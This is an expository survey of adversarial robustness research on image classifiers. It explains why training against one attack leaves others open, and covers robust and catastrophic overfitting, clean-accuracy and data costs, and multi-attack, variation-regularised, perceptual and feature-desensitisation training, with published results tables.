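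In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) report much higher scores. Their detector compares an image's feature vector from an ordinary network with a second version of the image, made by converting each pixel to a whole number and rounding it up or down to a prime according to a secret list of bits. The detector finds the reference images most similar to each version, takes six measurements of how far the two sets differ, and passes them to a support vector machine.

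Kaul and colleagues trained the detector on FGSM and PGD and tested it on four other attacks. For comparison, the table includes Feature Squeezing, an older method that blurs the image slightly and checks how much the classifier's prediction changes.

| Test attack | New detector: accuracy | New detector: attacks caught | Feature Squeezing: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.5% | 100% | 90% |
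| Square | 93.5% | 98% | 94.5% |
| Rotation and shifting | 95.5% | 99% | 92.5% |
| Patch | 95% | 100% | 89.5% |

Some of the four attacks differ from training much more than others. Square makes the same kind of bounded pixel change as PGD but searches at random instead of following the gradient, so it mainly tests robustness to a new search algorithm. Rotation and patches are new kinds of change, but the patches were 8 or 16 pixels wide on images 32 pixels wide, so the larger ones covered a quarter of the picture. Feature Squeezing sets its threshold without any attacked images and still came within a few points on most attacks, which suggests the test was fairly easy.

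If the test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the figures imply that the new detector flagged about 5% to 11% of clean images. In a system where one image in 1,000 is an attack, a false alarm rate of 10% would mean about 100 false alarms for every attack caught.

The choice of settings could also have affected the results. Increasing the number of nearest neighbours from 8 to 10 reduced accuracy from 97.9% to 86.2%. If the developers chose this setting by looking at the test attacks, those attacks were not fully held out.

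As with SimCat, the four held-out attacks were not designed to account for the detector. In a separate test with adaptive attacks, detection fell to between 84% and 90%. The attacker knew the design but not the secret bits, and averaged over guesses of them. The attack was designed to keep the image's features close to their original values instead of directly lowering the detector's score. Because rounding masks gradients, the attack would also need a smooth substitute for that step, but Kaul and colleagues don't mention one when they describe it. An attacker who learned the bits or used a better search might evade the detector far more often.

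## Why training against one attack leaves others open

Many classifiers in these benchmarks resisted the attack they were trained against but failed when the attack changed. This can happen because resisting different attacks requires different features, because protection depends on the training budget, because the classifier overfits, or because the perturbation set includes changes that alter the true label. Researchers have proved some of this for simple synthetic data, but the evidence from trained networks is less clear.

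### Features that resist one attack and not another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data no classifier can resist two kinds of attack at once. Their data have two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and two kinds of feature:

- **One strong feature**, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- **Many weak features**, x₁ to x_d, each follow a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1. The mean is tiny, because η = α/√d for some constant α.

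Suppose p₀ is 95%, d is 10,000 and α is 2, so that η = 0.02. One weak feature gives almost no information about the class, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 or −200, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 100. The sign of the sum therefore gives the right class 97.7% of the time.

An L∞ attack with ε = 2η = 0.04 can move every weak feature by 0.04 towards the other class. This shifts their mean from 0.02y to −0.02y, which is the other class's mean, but changes x₀ by at most 0.04. An L1 attack of size 2 can turn x₀ into −x₀, but an attack of the same size on the weak features changes their sum by at most 2.

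| Classifier uses | No attack | L∞ attack reverses the weak features | L1 attack reverses x₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| only x₀ | 95.0% | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| only the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% |
| both, weighted for clean data | 99.2% | 9.8% | 90.2% |

In every row, the two accuracies under attack add up to 100%, because the L∞ attack on one class produces the same distribution of inputs as the L1 attack on the other. After the L∞ attack, examples of class +1 have weak features that look like class −1 and a strong feature that is usually +1. The same is true of examples of class −1 after the L1 attack. No classifier can tell these two groups apart, so one that labels 70% of such inputs +1 is right on 70% of the first group and 30% of the second. The same argument works with the classes swapped. Average accuracy over the two attacks therefore can't exceed 50%, which a classifier could get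 by always predicting +1. An attacker who leaves alone any input that the classifier already gets wrong can only lower this average.

The proof assumes that the strong and weak features are independent within each class, since a mismatch between them might otherwise reveal the attack. It also assumes that the classifier has no other information and that each budget is large enough to reverse a whole group of features. With slightly different budgets (1.5η for L∞ and 3 for L1), Tramèr and Boneh found a nonlinear classifier with at most 35% error against an attacker who picks one of the two attacks for each input. But an attacker who uses part of each budget can set both x₀ and the mean of the weak features to zero, which leaves no information about the class.

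Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar conflict between L∞ attacks and small shifts of an image. They arranged the features in a grid, where a shift can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. If the attacker can move the strong feature to 49 positions, one classifier can keep its error below 10% against L∞ attacks, and another can do so against shifts. But any single classifier has an error of at least about 42.5%, averaged over the two attacks.

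The dual norms already implied such a conflict for linear heads, because L∞ training concentrates weight on a few features and L1 training spreads it out. The new proofs apply to every classifier, but only on these invented distributions, which Tramèr and Boneh describe as much simpler than real data.

Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the theory. A network trained on L∞ attacks at 4/255 kept 71.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose between L∞ and L1 for each image. A network trained on rotations and shifts had 0.0% accuracy under L∞ attacks. These failures alone don't prove a conflict between features, because the networks weren't trained on the attacks that caused them. Training on both L∞ and L1 attacks is a better test, and it gave 61.1% accuracy against the attacker who could choose. A single network that matched the L∞-trained network on L∞ attacks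 and the L1-trained network on L1 attacks could have reached 66.2%. But the jointly trained networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data, so the five-point gap could come from either overfitting or a conflict between features.

Tramèr and Boneh saw how a network trained on handwritten digits learned a defence that worked against only one attack. Most pixels in these images are black, with a value of 0. After training against L∞ attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the network's first layer didn't respond to pixel values below about 0.3, so the attack couldn't activate most of that layer. An L1 or L2 attack can raise a few pixels above that threshold. The network's accuracy was 91.4% under L∞ attacks but 6.8% when the attacker could choose among all three norms.

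### Dependence on the training budget

A classifier can fail against the same kind of change it trained on if the attacker makes the change larger. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* tested this with five ResNet-18 networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 at one L∞ budget. The table shows their accuracy under 20-step PGD.

| Training budget | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
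|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 76.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 2/255 | 91.1% | 85.8% | 79.3% | 61.4% | 28.7% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 78.6% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 75.8% | 65.7% | 43.1% |

Training at 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 11 points, but it protects against smaller attacks nearly as well as training at those attacks' own budgets. The min-max objective would suggest this, because every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255. Training at 1/255 doesn't guarantee protection against larger changes, and accuracy against 8/255 attacks is only 20.5%.

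The data model of Tramèr and Boneh suggests why. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the sign of their sum is right 97.7% of the time without an attack, 84% under an L∞ attack of 0.01 and 50% under one of 0.02. The strong feature is right 95% of the time in all three cases. A classifier that has to choose between them does better with the weak features at budgets below about 0.0035, so training at such a budget would favour the features that a larger attack reverses.

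A larger network doesn't necessarily hold up better against budgets above the one it was trained on. One trained at 1/255 was more accurate than ResNet-18 at that budget (88.6% against 86.8%) but less accurate at 8/255 (14.1% against 20.5%). The same happened on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, two other image datasets. The paper proposes training one network over many budgets and giving it the budget as an extra input. That network reached 93.9% clean accuracy and 45.2% at 8/255. A defender would have to guess the attacker's budget, although the paper reports that the network still works well when the guess is wrong.

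Differences in attack budget can also make a new norm look harder to defend against than it is. *Not So Robust after All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2024) reports that a network trained on L2 attacks kept 82% accuracy under an L2 attack of 0.25 but only 54% under an L∞ attack of 0.025. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 0.025 gives an L2 change of 0.025 × √3,072 ≈ 1.4, more than five times the L2 test budget. This larger change probably explains some of the drop from 82% to 54%.

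### Robust overfitting

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that as adversarial training continues, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising, while robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls, often soon after the first cut in the learning rate. They called this robust overfitting. With ordinary training, image networks usually keep improving on test data, or at least don't get worse. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

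| Data | Training and test attack | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | L∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | L2, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

These networks fail on new images even under the attack they trained on, so a poor result against an unseen attack may partly reflect lost resistance to the known one. Larger networks had higher robust accuracy but still overfitted. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that overfitting is more severe at larger perturbation budgets and fairly mild at 2/255.

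The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training and kept the version of the network that scored highest. For a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, close to the peak of 53.3%. Training with penalties on the weights or with either of two standard ways of altering the training images ended with lower robust accuracy, between 44.8% and 51.2%.

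Most of TRADES's apparent lead over standard adversarial training in the earlier comparison, 56.6% to 47.0%, came from when training stopped. When Rice and colleagues stopped standard training at its best point, it reached 57.7% with the same type of network and a 20-step attack. They picked that point using the test set, which favours the result slightly, but Zhang and colleagues' figure for TRADES also relied on early stopping.

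More data works even better. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added images from an existing generator, trained only on CIFAR-10, to adversarial training. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at L∞ 8/255.

| Generated images | At the best point | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
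| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

With 500,000 generated images, the overfitting disappeared and early stopping no longer mattered. This remedy needs a generator that produces realistic, correctly labelled examples, and such a generator may be much harder to build for malware than for small photographs. Without one, developers still rely mainly on early stopping and on averaging the network's weights over training. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes both as only partial remedies.

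### Catastrophic overfitting to a one-step attack

Developers can avoid most of the computation in adversarial training by replacing PGD with the one-step FGSM. But the network may then learn to make that single step ineffective without becoming robust to other perturbations. A full-size step lands at the edge of the perturbation set, so a network could classify inputs correctly at the edge and still misclassify them halfway there. It could also learn gradients that send the step in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

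A network trained against one attack can quickly lose its resistance to another. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. In one epoch, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% while the network continued to resist FGSM, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Pan saved the network every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the FGSM and PGD attacks went from similar (cosine similarity 0.82) to unrelated (0.00).

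Even a slightly stronger test might not have revealed the collapse, since accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the network. The training itself produced this effect, which is called gradient masking.

Pan attributes the collapse to a drift in the network's weights that barely changes the training loss. A running average of the weights stayed robust. Along a straight path from that average to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value. Training therefore does little to move the weights back. The measurements support this account, but Pan's mathematical argument is informal.

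Several remedies now make one-step training competitive. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes N-FGSM, which starts the step from random noise that can exceed the perturbation budget. GradAlign penalises changes in the gradient's direction. NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Pan also uses penalties of that kind, and resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack.

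| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM alone | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| Pan's method | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

A network trained with FGSM alone scores well above zero because the developer keeps the version with the best accuracy under PGD on held-out images, which usually comes from before the collapse. NuAT's results show that a remedy tuned on one dataset can fail on another. *SORA* (2026) also warns that many fast methods need much more tuning than is apparent.

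Pan's method took about half as long as PGD training. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without resets and none of four did with them, but with so few runs, the failure rate with resets could still be as high as 53%. The resets never triggered on the other two datasets, so the good results there come from the penalties. The timing of a reset also matters. In one run, a threshold of 10 points instead of 8 delayed the reset by one epoch, and final robust accuracy was 7.9% instead of 50.6%.

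### Changes that alter the true label

Adversarial training relies on the correct answer staying the same under every change in the perturbation set. If a change does alter the correct answer, the classifier learns to ignore a difference that matters, a fault known as excessive invariance. Suppose a scam filter trains on messages with any one word deleted, always keeping the original label. "Never share your password with callers" is harmless, but deleting the first word produces a request that a scammer might send, and the filter learns to let it through. Attackers can exploit this by changing an input's meaning without changing the classifier's answer, so a test that checks only whether the answer changes won't find the problem.

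The same thing can happen in feature space if a training attack deletes one of the conserved features that Tong and colleagues identified, such as the path to a PDF's malicious script.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found such changes within the standard image budget of 8/255 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their most robust network misclassified under AutoAttack and showed them to three members of their team and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. The people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly 25 percentage points less than for the clean versions. The team judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original object. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

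When an attack changed what the picture showed, the network sometimes changed its answer to match, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A classifier could therefore reach 100% on the benchmark only by giving labels that people would reject. Without the images whose original labels no longer fit, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The study is small, and the raters belonged to the research team. It is good evidence that the usual budget can require excessive invariance, but it doesn't measure how often trained classifiers have it. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that training attacks also create invalid images, so the training objective does encourage excessive invariance.

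### The cost in clean accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues introduced the model with one strong feature and many weak ones to show that robustness can reduce clean accuracy. In the worked example, the best classifier on clean data uses both kinds of feature and is right 99.2% of the time. A classifier that has to withstand the L∞ attack does best by ignoring the weak features, and is then right 95% of the time. More training data can't remove this loss, because the weak features carry information and the attacker can reverse them.

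In trained networks, the loss of clean accuracy is much less fixed. The ResNet-18 in the budget experiment fell from 95.1% to 84.1% clean accuracy after adversarial training at 8/255. With 50 million generated images and a much larger network, Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.7% and 73.7%. The best ordinary classifiers get close to 100% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so some loss remains, but much of the ResNet-18's larger loss evidently came from limited data and network size.

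Extra data also reduces the clean accuracy lost when TRADES puts more weight on stability. With a million generated images, raising that weight from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.0. In Zhang and colleagues' original experiments, raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by about five points.

Part of the loss in clean accuracy may come from attacking some training examples too strongly. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, looked at images that a network classifies correctly but that an attack can push across the decision boundary with less than a tenth of the usual budget. Weakening the training attack on these images improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robustness, while weakening it on the other images made the network much less robust. They argue that full-strength attacks on images near the boundary mostly add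 noise, which makes the boundary needlessly complicated. If so, a developer can recover some clean accuracy without collecting new data.

### The cost in training data

Robust classifiers can need more training examples than standard ones, even when a linear rule is enough. Schmidt and colleagues proved this for data in which each class follows a single normal distribution. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with a mean of +1 or −1 depending on the class and a standard deviation of 10. The learner multiplies each training example by its label and averages the results to get the weights of a linear head.

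| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L∞ attack, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 100 | almost 100% | almost 100% |

When the head is trained on one example, every weight is mostly noise. On a clean input, the resulting errors largely cancel when the head sums its 10,000 terms. An attacker can make the errors accumulate instead, because the most harmful change to each feature depends on the sign of its weight, whether or not that weight is correct. The learner therefore needs about ten times as many examples to do as well under attack as it does on clean data.

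Schmidt and colleagues' result limits every learning method, not just averaging. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) summarises it as saying that the amount of data needed grows polynomially with the number of input dimensions. Not all of that data has to be labelled. In the same model, Wang, Ye and colleagues prove that a number of unlabelled examples proportional to √d can close the gap, because a classifier trained on a few labelled examples can label the rest well enough. On real images, Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier to CIFAR-10. With early stopping, this raised robust accuracy from 53.1% to 59.8%.

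Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained their best network on 500 million images, counting repeats. About one in eight was a real CIFAR-10 image, and the rest were generated. They estimated that, with 2024 methods, matching human performance under attack would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs.

At the other extreme, adversarial training on very little data can make a classifier less robust than ordinary training does. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* reports a 2022 experiment with 20 bird photographs and an attack that changes the lighting. The average error under attack was 29.1% after ordinary training and 33.5% after adversarial training, although both used early stopping. With many more photographs, adversarial training produced the more robust classifier.

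## Training for several attacks and for attacks not yet seen

A developer who knows of several attacks can train against all of them, usually with a single classifier. Training a separate classifier for each attack and combining their answers is not reliable, because, as Tramèr and Boneh point out, an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one attack, may resist neither attack. Training a single classifier requires a rule for combining the attacks.

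### Average and worst-case losses

For each training example, the developer runs every attack and records the losses L₁ to Lₙ. Tramèr and Boneh describe two ways to combine them:

average loss = (L₁ + … + Lₙ) / n

worst-case loss = max(L₁, …, Lₙ)

Averaging the loss over attacks gives every attack equal weight. Training on the worst-case loss instead prepares the classifier for an attacker who picks the most harmful attack for each input, which is usually a more realistic assumption in security.

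A linear head shows how the two differ. Suppose w = (1.5, 0.5), b = 0, x = (1, 0.3) and y = +1, so the clean margin is 1.65. The table lists three attacks, the change to w from a gradient step on each (with a learning rate of 1), and the margins after one step on each combined loss.

| Attack | Attacked features | Loss | Change to w | Margin now | After average-loss step | After worst-case step |
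|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, ε = 0.5 | (0.50, −0.20) | 0.42 | (+0.17, −0.07) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| L2, ε = 0.7 | (0.34, 0.08) | 0.46 | (+0.12, +0.03) | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| L1, ε = 1 | (0.00, 0.30) | 0.62 | (0.00, +0.14) | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

The average loss is 0.50, and its step averages the three changes, giving w = (1.60, 0.53). The worst-case loss is 0.62, and its step uses only the L1 attack, giving w = (1.50, 0.64). Training against the L∞ attack lowers the second feature's weight because that attack makes the feature negative. Training against the L1 attack raises the second feature's weight because that attack removes the first feature. The worst-case step improves the weakest margin about four times as much as the average step does, but it lowers the margin against the L∞ attack.

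### Multi Steepest Descent

Both losses depend on a separate search for each attack, and each search ignores the changes that the others allow. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combine the searches in a method called Multi Steepest Descent (MSD):

1. Start with no change, δ = 0.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current attacked image.
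3. From the current δ, take one step suited to each norm. The L∞ step moves every pixel slightly, the L2 step follows the gradient, and the L1 step moves only 5 to 20 pixels.
4. Project each result back into its own norm's perturbation set.
5. Compute the loss for each result and keep the one with the highest loss as the new δ.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5, then train on the final attacked image.

Worst-case training completes three searches and then selects the strongest result. MSD makes this selection at every step, so a search that stalls under one norm can continue under another.

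Maini and colleagues tested their networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a wide range of attacks, including some that don't use gradients. The last column shows union accuracy, the share of images that the network classified correctly under every attack.

| Training | Clean | L∞, 0.03 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
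| Worst-case loss | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average loss | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD had the best union accuracy, and its accuracy against L∞ attacks was less than three points below that of the L∞-only network. It also had the best union accuracy on handwritten digits, at 58.4%, but the worst-case loss (42.1%) beat the average loss (34.9%) on that dataset, so the order of these two simpler methods depends on the dataset.

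Gradient masking is part of the problem on digits. Tramèr and Boneh found that even networks trained on all three norms learned to ignore small pixel values, which only hides the gradient from L1 and L2 attacks. MSD reduced the problem and was easier to tune than the worst-case loss. About 40% of the MSD settings that Maini and colleagues tried gave more than 50% union accuracy on digits, while only 10% of the worst-case loss settings gave more than 40%.

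A later comparison found a smaller advantage. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them with AutoAttack at L∞ 8/255 and L2 128/255. MSD kept 46.1% and 59.0% accuracy, only about two points more in each norm than ordinary L∞ training. Their method, which trains one copy of the network for each norm and averages the copies' weights, reached 46.2% and 65.1%, with higher clean accuracy. The paper's "union" score is the average of the two accuracies, so it is a poor measure of robustness to an attacker who can choose between the norms. *S2O* (2026) added a penalty on the statistics of the network's weights to an existing multi-norm method and reported the best union accuracy over L∞, L2 and L1 attacks.

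These tests used the same norms as training, so only the search algorithms were new. Maini and colleagues also left L2 out of MSD training on digits, and accuracy under an L2 attack was only two points lower than when training included L2. But they measured this with PGD, which had often overestimated robustness on the same dataset.

### Mixed attacks and the cost of adding more

An attacker can also combine two attacks, for example by rotating an image by half the allowed angle and adding half the allowed noise. Tramèr and Boneh tested such combinations against networks trained with the worst-case loss.

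| Data and attacks | Attacker picks one | Attacker mixes them |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation or shifting | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Digits, L∞ and rotation or shifting | 83.8% | 62.6% |

For a linear head, mixing norm-bounded attacks gives the attacker no advantage. In the worked example, the L∞ attack lowers the margin by 1.0 and the L1 attack by 1.5, so half of each lowers it by 1.25, less than the L1 attack alone. Rotation and noise don't combine this way, so a classifier trained on every known attack separately can still be vulnerable to combinations of them.

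Training on the average or worst-case loss requires a full search for every attack, so computation grows in proportion to the number of attacks. With three norms and 50 steps each, this takes 150 forward and 150 backward passes per image. MSD takes at most 200 forward passes but only 50 backward ones, because it uses one gradient for all three norms. However, it works only if every attack takes small steps on the same variables, which excludes a mixture of noise and rotation.

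A simpler way to save training time is to draw one attack at random for each batch. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) compared this with training on the average loss and on the worst-case loss, using CIFAR-10 with L2 and L∞ attacks, image warping and colour shifts. Random drawing took 13 hours and reached 30.8% union accuracy. Training on the average loss took 52 hours and did no better, at 30.4%. Training on the worst-case loss took 61 hours and reached 37.4%.

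### Variation regularisation

Training on more attacks doesn't help directly with an attack that nobody has thought of. One approach is to limit how far any known attack can move the features, in the hope that new attacks will then move them less too. Dai and colleagues (2022) call the quantity they limit variation:

V(φ, S) = average over inputs z of max over z′, z″ ∈ S(z) of ‖φ(z′) − φ(z″)‖₂

Here S(z) is the set of attacked versions of z that the developer knows about. Variation regularisation adds λ·V(φ, S) to the adversarial training loss. To estimate V, PGD changes two copies of the same image at once to push their features as far apart as possible.

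Now suppose the real attacker has a larger set T, which contains S and some unknown changes. Dai and colleagues prove that

average loss under T − average loss under S ≤ ρσ · V(φ, T)

where σ limits how fast the head's output can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The reason is simple. The worst input in S and the worst input in T both belong to T, so on average their features are at most V(φ, T) apart, and the losses can differ by at most ρσ times that distance.

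The bound contains V(φ, T), which the developer can't compute without knowing T. The bound is therefore useful only if low variation on S implies low variation on T. Formally, there must be an increasing function s, continuous at zero with s(0) = 0, such that V(φ, T) ≤ s(V(φ, S)) for every extractor that training could produce.

This condition can easily fail. Suppose the known attack changes only one pixel, which the extractor multiplies by a, while a new attack can also change a second pixel, which the extractor multiplies by b. Training can shrink a, which makes V(φ, S) tiny, but leave b as large as before. If b could never exceed 10a, the variation under both attacks would be at most ten times the known variation, and the bound would apply to the new attack.

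Dai and colleagues prove that the condition holds for linear extractors and norm-bounded attacks if there is a limit on how much more the extractor stretches one direction than another. For neural networks they have only measurements. In 315 saved versions of a ResNet-18, variation over a larger set of L∞ or L2 perturbations stayed below a fixed multiple of variation over the perturbations used in training. They didn't measure this for warping or colour changes, and they warn that the bound can be very loose.

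If the extractor is frozen, V(φ, S) can't change. Dai and colleagues applied the penalty to the classifier's final scores (the logits), and a developer who trains only a head could do the same. Penalizing the logits also prevents training from shrinking the features and enlarging the head's weights to compensate.

The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In every column after clean accuracy, the attacker may also use the training attack. Warping moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values, and the last column adds colour shifts.

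| Training | Clean | Training attack | L∞, 12/255 | L2, 1.0 | Warping | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.5 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| L2, 0.5, with penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L∞, 8/255, with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |

The penalty raised accuracy by 14 to 34 points against warping, which is a new kind of attack. The norm tests used either a larger budget or a different norm. Colour shifts were also a new kind of attack, but they tested little because they fooled either L∞-trained network only on images where the L∞ attack had already succeeded. The penalty lowered the L∞-trained network's clean accuracy by ten points, and an attacker who could choose among all the attacks still succeeded on about seven images in eight.

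The best setting for λ isn't obvious either. Dai and colleagues report values from 0.1 to 1 for different networks and datasets.

### Perceptual adversarial training

A developer can instead train against a set of attacks broad enough to include most that a person wouldn't notice. Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this with a distance called LPIPS. LPIPS passes two images through a fixed neural network and measures how far apart their internal features are. The training attack may change an image's pixels in any way that keeps its LPIPS distance from the original below ε. A slight warp can change many pixel values considerably but the features only a little, so it can fall within this limit.

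This is the reverse of a feature-space attack. The attack changes a real image, and the features only set the limit.

Dai and colleagues compared versions of this training on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50. The union covers L∞ attacks at 8/255, L2 attacks at 1.0, warping and colour shifts. The last column shows results against LPA, a stronger attack that searches within an LPIPS distance of up to 0.5.

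| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Warping | Colour | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS, ε = 0.5 | 86.6% | 38.8% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 60.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| LPIPS, ε = 1 | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |
| ε = 0.5, with variation penalty | 85.1% | 31.4% | 37.1% | 44.9% | 80.5% | 24.9% | 29.7% |
| ε = 1, with variation penalty | 72.5% | 29.4% | 35.1% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 28.8% | 30.8% |

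The 27.8% union accuracy is high for a network that never trained on any of the four attacks. These attacks construct their changes differently from the LPIPS attack, but Dai and colleagues note that the LPIPS attack is stronger than all four and can produce a large part of the perturbations they can. The result is therefore better evidence that the training perturbations were well chosen than that the network is robust to perturbations outside that set. Accuracy under warping rose from 5.8% to 64.5% when ε doubled, which would fit this explanation if most of the warps lay beyond the smaller budget.

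The LPA column shows a different weakness. The network trained at ε = 1 classified only 9.8% of images correctly under LPA at half that budget. LPA uses a different algorithm to search among the same image changes that training allowed, so its success means that the training search missed many harmful ones. Adding the variation penalty tripled accuracy under LPA without lowering clean accuracy. At ε = 0.5, the penalty also greatly improved accuracy against warping, but it lowered accuracy against L∞ and L2 attacks by about seven points.

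Perceptual training needs a distance that roughly matches which changes an attacker can make and still succeed. LPIPS does this for human viewers. A malware developer doesn't care whether an edited program looks similar, only whether it runs, so training a malware classifier this way would need another kind of distance.

### Making attacked features look clean

If nobody can tell from a feature vector whether an input was attacked, the head should treat attacked and clean inputs alike. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2021) built a training method on this idea in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*. It adds a third network, the discriminator, which tries to recognise attacked inputs from their features. For each batch, the developer runs PGD on the images and then makes three updates:

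1. Train the extractor and the head to classify the clean images correctly.
2. Train the discriminator to distinguish clean from attacked features within each class.
3. Train the extractor to make the attacked features look clean to the discriminator.

Comparing features within each class matters because the extractor could otherwise fool the discriminator by giving attacked images of cats features like those of clean images of dogs. The head never trains on attacked images.

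The method comes from domain adaptation, which studies how to move a classifier from one source of data to another. A theorem from that field gives

error under attack ≤ clean error + d/2 + c

where d measures how well the best discriminator could separate clean from attacked features, and c is the lowest combined error that any single head could achieve on both. If the features are indistinguishable, d is zero.

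The theorem guarantees very little for a new attack. Each attack produces its own distribution of features and its own d, and training reduces d only for the attack it uses. Even for that attack, the discriminator may miss a difference that a better one would find, so the measured d can be too low. Bashivan and colleagues found that a discriminator trained on L∞ PGD could predict fairly well how much other attacks would reduce accuracy, but they say that robustness to untested attacks isn't guaranteed.

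They trained on L∞ attacks at about 8/255 and tested on nine attacks. These differed in search algorithm, norm and budget, but all made bounded changes to pixel values. None warped the image or changed its overall colours, so none was a new kind of attack. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for their better version.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 85.9% | 40.1% | 40.3% | 36.1% |
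| TRADES | 81.9% | 53.3% | 40.2% | 43.5% |
| Feature desensitisation | 86.0% | 59.4% | 62.4% | 37.3% |

The new method beats standard training by 19 points under PGD, but under AutoAttack it loses almost all of that lead and falls behind TRADES. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy of 13 out of 49 defences by more than 10 points.

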